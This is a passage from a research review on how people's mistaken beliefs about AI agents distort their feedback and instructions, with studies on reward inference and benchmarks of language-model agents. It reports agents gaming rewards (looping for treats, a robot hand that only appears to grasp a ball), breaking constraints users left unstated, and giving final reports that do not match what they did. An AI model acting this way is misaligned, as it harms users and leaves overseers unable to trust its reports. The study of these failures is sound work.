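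Suppose an agent can stop with 0 points or gamble. If it gambles, it then makes a choice that wins or loses 1 point, and it always chooses badly because no feedback covers that choice. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a user who expects it to win 51% of the time values the gamble at $0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.018$ points and approves. A user who expects 49% values it at −0.018 and rightly disapproves. These values differ by 0.036, so the bound allows a loss of 0.36, but an agent that gambles loses 0.9. The proof works if $\delta$ is the distance from the user's belief to the agent's real ability, which is 0.918 here, rather than to another belief that happens to give the right answer.

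In simulations on a grid with cliffs, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the simulated user thought it did:

| Agent's random moves | Average score if the user assumes none | Average score if the user assumes the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate user beliefs helped the clumsier agents, which otherwise learned to walk too close to the cliffs. But the agent that moved randomly 10% of the time did better when the user wrongly assumed it was perfect.

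They also showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well, showed others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and showed the rest no video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car saved time and the other drove more cautiously. People who had seen the crash preferred caution significantly more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash preferred caution more about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

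This evidence is weaker than the Elfie trial's. The final analysis kept only 138 of 259 participants and counted only answers given with extreme confidence. Watching a crash might also make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of the car. However, GPT-4 rated participants' written comments after the crash video as showing more concern about the car's skills.

### Rewards meant as messages

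A user can also be wrong about how the agent uses their feedback. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, describe a dog, Fido, whose owner wants him to follow a path into the house without trampling the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction, meaning "yes, that way". If Fido only wants biscuits, he should walk back and forth along the path forever.

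Suppose the house is three steps away, a biscuit is worth 1 point and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Walking straight in earns $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$ points. Stepping forwards and back forever earns a biscuit on every second step, for a total of 5.26, the same as the vacuum cleaner earned by endlessly dumping its dirt. The owner could fix this by giving biscuits only at the door or by punishing backward steps. Taking away 1 point for each backward step reduces the loop's total to 0.53.

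The loop does not arise if the learner reads feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants. After a series of actions $a_i$ in states $s_i$ and responses $f_i$, such a learner judges how likely it is that $\pi^*$ is the behaviour the teacher has in mind:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

When the learner gets a biscuit for stepping forwards, it treats the biscuit as evidence that the trainer wants a policy that steps forwards from that position. Further biscuits confirm this, but they give the learner no reason to go back and collect more.

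Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments to find out which kind of learner people act as if they are teaching. Participants responded to single actions by virtual dogs, trained a dog programmed to improve over time, and taught real learning algorithms of both kinds. They strongly tended to use rewards as messages. This resembles the mistake Booth and colleagues saw when designers scored each state by itself, but here the user may know exactly which behaviour they want and be communicating it clearly, and the agent misunderstands them if it treats the rewards as points to add up.

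### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

If feedback depends on both beliefs and wishes, software can try to estimate both. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) start with tasks where they already know what the user wants. They attribute any strange behaviour in those tasks to false beliefs about what actions do, since strange wishes can't explain it.

Their method assumes that the user chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. $Q$ is the value the user expects from the action, so it depends on $T^H$, what they think each action leads to:

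$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T^H(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

The software is given $R$ and searches for the $T^H$ that makes the user's observed actions most likely. It can then keep $T^H$ fixed and search for the reward that explains the user's actions in a new task.

Observing a user perform one known task is rarely enough to infer what they believe their actions do. If the user is always heading for the same door, the software can explain anything they do by assuming they think every action leads there. Observing journeys to several known destinations rules this out, because the same beliefs have to explain all of them. The software can also assume that the user expects each action to have an effect that some real action could produce, as when someone confuses left and right.

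Twelve people tested the method on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. From their play, the software inferred that they were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then replaced each of their commands with the one that would have the effect they seemed to expect. With this help, they landed significantly more often and crashed less. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, they gave an average rating of 5.25 out of 7 with the help and 2.75 without it.

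The help clearly worked, but the software may not have found a false belief. A player who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly would also seem to expect a slower game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real rules but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. They tested the second step, learning what the user wants, only with simulated users.

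Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, estimate beliefs and wishes at the same time from ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that the user imagines the best policy for the robot and gives higher ratings to behaviour that fits it. If the imagined policy assigns probabilities $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ to the robot's $n$ actions, the expected rating is

$$\text{highest rating} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^n \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

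Three actions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get a rating of about 4.3 out of 10, so one surprising action can sharply lower the rating. The software starts with a range of plausible rewards and beliefs and adjusts both until they predict the ratings well.

In one simulation, the user wrongly believed that the robot's "up" command moved it down and its "down" command moved it up. Two methods that assumed the user's beliefs were correct learned roughly the opposite of the true reward. Gong and Zhang's method recovered the right pattern, with about half the error of the other two.

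Twenty-four people then rated a robot that fetched coffee in the rain. It could get wet, or hold an umbrella and risk spilling the coffee. Twelve people rated a robot on wheels and the other twelve rated a humanoid. Before watching, the humanoid's raters thought spills were more likely than the wheeled robot's raters did (3.58 against 2.92 out of 5) and cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). But in the simulation, the humanoid was less likely to spill.

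The method correctly inferred from the later ratings that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. A version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. The groups compared were small, and only one question measured what people really wanted. Still, the comparison goes further than the Elfie trial by showing that ignoring real people's beliefs can reverse what software learns about their wishes.

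The estimate may not need to be exact. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examined simulated people who underestimated how often their actions would go wrong. When this mistake changed their behaviour only slightly, the error in the inferred reward was also small. By that standard, the user who fears the tiles is a hard case, because one false belief reverses their choice.

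### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no amount of observed behaviour can separate what people want from how they reason without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's false beliefs, biases and good sense. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

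Any reward can explain any policy, because there is always some planner that connects them. The user who sends the robot over the carpet might fit any of these descriptions:

- They like short routes and think the tiles are dangerous.
- They like long routes and know the tiles are safe.
- They want the robot to fall, but always choose whatever they think will work worst.
- They want nothing in particular and choose carpet out of habit.

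The third description predicts the same choices as the first in every house, although it sounds absurd, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the choices unchanged. Watching the user for longer therefore does not help distinguish the two descriptions.

Preferring simple explanations does little to rule out such descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Reversing both adds only a few symbols to the program, so the absurd description is almost as simple as the sensible one. A description in which the person has no real wishes and just follows their policy can be even simpler. They also argue, less formally, that any realistic account of human biases is likely to be complicated.

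They conclude that software needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People make such assumptions all the time. For example, they assume that a chess player who loses was trying to win.

Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result applies only when the reasoning process is unknown. They assume that users choose well given their own wishes and beliefs. This excludes the user who wants the robot to fall, but not the user who likes long routes, since that person also chooses well. Gong and Zhang accept that several combinations of wishes and beliefs may fit the same ratings.

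Carefully chosen situations can then separate some of the combinations. If the user chooses between a long and a short route that are both carpeted, their choice will show whether they like long routes. Putting a gate across the stairs could distinguish a dislike of tiles from a fear of falling, because only someone who fears a fall will then choose the tiles. Another test is to tell the user that the tiles are safe and see whether their answer changes, much as Shaheen and colleagues did with Elfie. These tests also rely on assumptions, such as that the user notices the gate and believes what they are told.

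### When people misjudge what they have seen

In the cases so far, the user knew what the agent did but misjudged what would follow. Users can also be wrong about what the agent did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of its behavior. They sometimes approved when the hand only appeared to be holding the ball because it was in front of it.

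Lang and Forré propose crediting the feedback to what the person thinks happened. They describe behaviour by its *features*, such as "the ball is grasped". Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present in behaviour $\xi$, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ how strongly the person believes it is present after seeing video $o$. If $R_\omega$ is how much they value the feature, the true value of the behaviour and the person's feedback are

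$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

Suppose there are two features, "grasped" and "near the ball", and the person scores two videos:

| Video | What happened | What the person believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in front of the ball | Near | Near and grasped | 10 |
| Hand beside the ball | Near | Near | 1 |

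Software that interprets the scores by what actually happened has two different scores, 10 and then 1, for the same behaviour. If it averages them, it assigns 5.5 to being near the ball and gets no information about grasping. Software that uses the person's beliefs can solve two equations, $R_{\text{near}} + R_{\text{grasped}} = 10$ and $R_{\text{near}} = 1$, to find that grasping is worth 9. It can then train the hand to grasp the ball even though the person has never seen it do so.

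From the first video alone, the software could calculate that the two features are worth 10 points together, but not how to divide the points between them. It could value a real grasp correctly, but not a hand that is merely near the ball. The ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the person has believed they saw. Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity.

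Nobody knows exactly which features a person uses. Lang and Forré show that a model with different features can be good enough if it *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. This holds if a linear translation turns the model's features into the person's and fits the person's beliefs about each video. For example, a model might have separate features for "fingers closed around the ball" and "ball moves with the hand", while the person has a single idea of grasping that combines them. If a covering model is also complete, it can be used in place of the true one. Richer models are more likely to cover the person's ideas, but they may need more varied videos because there are more values to work out.

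The paper suggests building covering models from large pretrained AI models, whose internal features may include the ones people use. The proposal is still theoretical, and it depends on knowing when the camera angle fooled the person, since software that wrongly assumes they saw a grasp will misread their approval in a new way.

### Correcting beliefs before asking

It may be easier to correct a false belief before the user gives feedback than to infer it afterwards. *Hindsight simulation*, proposed by Liang and colleagues in 2025, shows evaluators the simulated consequences of an AI's behaviour before they judge it. The user who fears the tiles, for instance, could watch the robot cross them safely 20 times in simulation. If the chance of falling were really 20% on each crossing, this would happen only about 1% of the time, so a reasonable user who trusts the simulator should change their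 mind.

Like any preview, this depends on an accurate simulator and enough runs. With a 10% chance of falling, the carpet is the better route because it loses 10 points on average, against $4 + 10 = 14$ for the other route, but there is still a 12% chance that all 20 crossings will finish without a fall.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about the agent's known limitations and regularly showing them videos of what its current policy does. They add that the videos should be a representative sample. Showing only the successes could create a false belief instead of correcting one, and their experiment shows that a single video can change the feedback people give.

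## Giving instructions to language-model agents

Many people now give agents their objectives in ordinary language. The agent is a large language model that can also act, for example by using a browser, editing files or moving money. Someone who tells it to "pay my rent" hasn't said which account to use or when to pay, so the agent has to decide both.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* gives the example of a bank customer who asks the bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately with all the money in the customer's checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. Either payment would meet the stated goal of paying the rent.

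A language-model agent fills gaps in its instructions, as the beginning programmers Pea studied expected a programming language to do. The user therefore has to predict what the agent can do and also how it will fill each gap, which is possible only for the gaps the user notices.

A false belief about an agent's abilities can also cause trouble even when the instruction is clear. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) gives the example of a .gitignore file, which lists files that a programmer wants to keep out of a project's shared history. A user who thinks a coding agent can't read those files may unknowingly let it send sensitive data to another company.

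### Instructions for a colleague and for an AI

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals from their own institution to describe a project lasting several months, once for a new colleague and once for an AI agent, with 20 minutes for each description. All had experience with long-running AI tools. The researchers told them that the AI was competent and ran on the best models of the time, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

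Participants' descriptions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. They gave the colleague a general direction and the AI a rigid procedure. All of them specified what the AI should produce, and many also told it which sources to use and when to stop and report. One required the AI to get its search criteria approved before looking for papers. Another gave the AI explicit permission to explore, which nobody thought a colleague needed.

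Petridis and colleagues summarise these beliefs by saying that participants saw AI as a "literal executor", which follows the letter of an instruction but misses its spirit. Some of the participants' worries don't fit that description. One participant feared that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a sophisticated system that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would choose a simpler one. That AI would be filling a gap badly rather than being too literal, because the instruction doesn't say which database to use. Detailed steps help in both cases, but if the agent fills gaps, the user also has to worry about everything the steps leave open.

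Nobody ran these instructions, so the study shows what people believed about AI, but not whether they were right or whether the longer instructions would have led to better work.

### First attempts with commercial agents

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), 31 people tried two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before. Each attempted two tasks, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides for a short talk, and described their thoughts as they worked.

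Most people completed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were easy. But many hesitated over what to type because they couldn't tell how much work the agent would do in response, a behaviour the paper calls "prompt gambling". Some tried to stay in control by giving the agent only the first step, but the agent treated that step as the whole task, which left them feeling trapped. Others tried to put every detail into the opening prompt.

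The people who gave only the first step knew what they wanted, but they mispredicted how the agent would interpret a partial request. Others were wrong about what the agent could do or what it needed from them:

- One thought they had to supply source material for the slides, but the agent did the research itself.
- When Operator asked people to take over the browser so that they could sign in, some thought it wanted them to make the slides.
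- When Operator froze without an error message, some blamed their own computer's settings.

The agents also filled gaps in users' instructions in ways the users disliked. One person asked for slides about bats and got a series of pictures with hardly any text, which would suit only a speaker who already knew a lot about bats. Another complained that the agent hadn't asked whether they wanted one bed or two. A third pointed out that the agent doesn't ask for details that users don't think to give.

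Shome and colleagues looked for kinds of difficulty but didn't measure how common each was. Both products may have changed since the study, and OpenAI has built Operator into ChatGPT Agent.

### When the user hasn't decided

Some gaps exist because the user doesn't have a preference yet, the problem Jo and colleagues describe. They partly blame the products, because an empty text box encourages people to ask for a finished result and a flat subscription makes each extra prompt feel free.

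One research proposal is for the AI to first identify the type of task and how far the user has got with it. The AI would then ask someone with a vague idea for a story how its main ideas fit together, and would write a draft for someone with a full outline. It is not yet known whether an AI can judge the user's stage reliably.

### Can a model work out what the user left out?

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan adapted the goal alignment method for language models. The method infers a user's unstated goals from the user's plan. They generated 500 planning problems, 100 in each of five standard domains. In each problem, the user's true goal contained two to six facts, and they hid at least one of these from the robot. They also gave the user false beliefs about the starting situation, which made a shorter plan seem possible.

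A language model then received the user's version of the problem, the robot's version, the user's plan and the part of the goal available to the robot, which was about half on average. The model had to list every fact in the goal, and its answer was correct only if it included all of them and nothing else.

None of the models asked a question without being told to. This is weak evidence about how they would behave in a real conversation, because the prompt required a final answer and nobody was there to reply.

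In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions. Another language model, which knew the true goal, played the user and answered them. The table shows the share of correct answers for the two models that completed most of the problems:

| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
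| Serving snacks | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Drivers and trucks | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Planetary rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellites | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |
| Average | 18% | 24% | 29% | 24% |

Questions helped Gemma a lot with blocks and made little difference elsewhere, while Qwen did worse in every domain except blocks. With a slightly different prompt, Gemma's average rose from 12% to 27% and Qwen's stayed almost the same (23% and 24%).

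The results were poor partly because the models added facts the user didn't want. With the first prompt, after the models asked questions, the share of answers containing such additions rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

The simulated user caused part of the problem, and its mistakes were different from those real people would make. Sometimes it listed the goal, which should have made the task trivial. At other times it gave false or misleading answers, such as saying there were no goals beyond those already listed when the robot hadn't seen the list.

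These were also mid-sized open models, with 26 and 27 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current agents. Even a more capable model often couldn't tell what the user wants from the plan alone. A plan to pay the rent by credit card at the end of the month fits a user who cares about the card, the date or both. The agent can find out which only by asking, so a perfect score without questions may be impossible.

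The experiment also leaves out part of the problem in the bank example. Sikes and Sreedharan hid goals at random, so the omissions had nothing to do with the user's false beliefs. Real omissions may be easier to guess if the agent can see which beliefs caused them.

### What newer agents do when something is missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks with different kinds of information removed from the instructions. The tests covered every combination of five models and four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work.

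| Missing from the instructions | Agent finishes the task | Agent respects the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal is missing, the user can see that something is wrong because the agent usually fails to finish. Without the constraints, the agent finishes as often as before but almost always does something the user would have forbidden. The researchers deliberately included tools that broke the constraints, so 4.7% isn't a typical rate. An agent also can't be expected to obey a rule it has no way of knowing, but users create the same situation whenever they leave out a rule because they can't imagine the agent breaking it.

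Huang and colleagues also estimated how much the agents' own questions could have helped. Nobody answered the questions, so the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked one with that agent's average result under complete instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. With complete instructions, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time, so they appear to have asked a question in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints ($0.032/0.765$), perhaps because an agent that doesn't know about a constraint has no obvious reason to ask.

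An agent can get the right result without understanding the request. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 tasks in which the user's request could refer to more than one item. The model Terra got the right result in 23 of them, but in 20 of those it chose the item before it had enough information to know which one the user meant. A user who sees only the results could easily conclude that the agent doesn't need clearer instructions.

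### Whether asking helps

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks that involved using websites. Each agent received either the original instruction or a simulated user's rewording of it. On average, the agents met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the reworded ones.

The agents could ask questions, but only 24% of the 609 questions they asked were about a requirement the user had left out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the simulated users' requests hardly changed, from 43% to 42%. On tasks that involved taking actions, its score with the original instructions fell from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user's answers introduced new constraints. Part of this fall may not be a real failure, since agents were scored on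 the original task and could lose points for doing what the user had just asked.

Missing information explains only part of the problem. Among the runs that scored lower with a simulated user's request than with the original request, 17% lost points only on requirements the user never mentioned. In 60%, the agent acted on what the user said but still got something wrong. One model played all the simulated users and did much of the scoring, so the proportions might differ with real users.

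The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at fixed points during a task. In one set of tasks, the table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts:

| When the agent learns the missing information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as the data source |
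|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal late has already built the wrong thing, but one that hasn't been told which input to use can often find it by exploring. Still, in a set of coding tasks, learning a missing constraint 90% of the way through raised the success rate from 56% to 68%, so the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification in the second half of a task is worse than none is too strong.

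The models in this study are now old (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and others of that generation), and some of the averages come from only a few tasks. The pattern probably depends more on the tasks than on the model, but the exact percentages may not hold for newer agents. Newer agents may also differ in how often they ask questions without being told to, which in this study ranged from 52% of sessions for GPT-5.2 to none for Gemini 3 Flash.

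Training can make a model ask questions more often. A model trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question for 86% of vague instructions. Its decision about whether to ask was correct for 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. Some other methods produced similar rates of questions but very different accuracy in deciding whether to ask, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent asks.

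### Expectations formed on older models

A user who learned to write instructions for one model may misjudge the next one. The professionals who wrote "railway tracks", or rigid steps for the model to follow, relied on their past experience with AI. Petridis and colleagues expect some of those steps to become unnecessary as models get better at inferring what people want.

TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports, based on Anthropic's data on how people use its agents, that models can do more than their users currently allow. This is some indirect evidence that users' beliefs about agents lag behind what the agents can do. But people may also limit an agent they know to be capable, for example because its mistakes would be expensive.

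Users seem to change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve each step, while experienced ones let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. These findings don't show whether experienced users predict the agent better or just trust it more. To measure any lag in users' expectations directly, researchers would have to ask the same people to predict how an old model and its replacement will behave.

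A change of model is a good time to recheck an instruction that has always worked. It may have worked only because the old model happened to fill its gaps as the user wanted.

### A worked instruction

The bank customer could replace "pay my rent" with this:

> Pay my January rent of $1,500 so that my landlord has all of it by 5 January. I'm assuming you can charge my credit card and schedule the payment for 31 December. If either assumption is wrong, tell me before you do anything else. Don't take money from my checking account or change any of my other payments. Before you schedule the payment, show me the amount, date, account and fees, and wait for my answer.

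Some parts of this have more evidence behind them than others:

| Part | Mistake it guards against | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The agent pays too little or too late | Good: in *AM-Bench*, agents rarely finished when the goal was missing |
| Assumptions | The user is wrong about what the agent can do | Reasoning only |
| What must not change | The agent reaches the goal in a harmful way | Good: agents in *AM-Bench* nearly always respected constraints they knew about |
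| Check-in | The agent fills a gap that the user didn't notice | Partial |

The second paragraph of the instruction states the user's assumptions because the agent usually can't tell what the user believes. If the bank doesn't accept credit cards for rent, the chatbot can now say so instead of quietly choosing another account. None of these studies tested whether stating assumptions prevents mistakes. Users also can't state beliefs they don't notice having, such as that card payments are free, though asking to see the fees may catch that one.

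The ban on using the checking account is worth stating even if the user is sure the chatbot will use the card. The ban might make the task impossible, but the chatbot should then report the problem, since the user has asked to be told if the card won't work. A long list of bans is riskier because each one could rule out a payment method the user would have accepted.

The check-in comes before the payment because an overdraft is hard to undo. Agents can follow such requests. Li and colleagues looked at runs where agents lost points on tasks that involved taking actions. In 40% of them, the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, or wanted to finish the job themselves, and the agent had correctly stopped. This figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore a request to stop. For a longer project, Petridis and colleagues suggest a small trial run, such as a literature review that covers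 only a few papers. They haven't tested this, but it would give the user a chance to correct misunderstandings about the goal before the agent does most of the work.

A customer who hasn't decided how to pay should first tell the agent, "Show me the ways I could pay my January rent, with the fees for each, and don't pay anything yet."

Afterwards, the customer should check the payment in the account itself. Li and colleagues found that in 26% of the runs where agents lost points on tasks that involved taking actions, the agent's final message didn't match what had happened. The figure was lower for GPT-6 Astra (14%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (6%), but a false report that the rent has been paid could still cost the customer a late fee.
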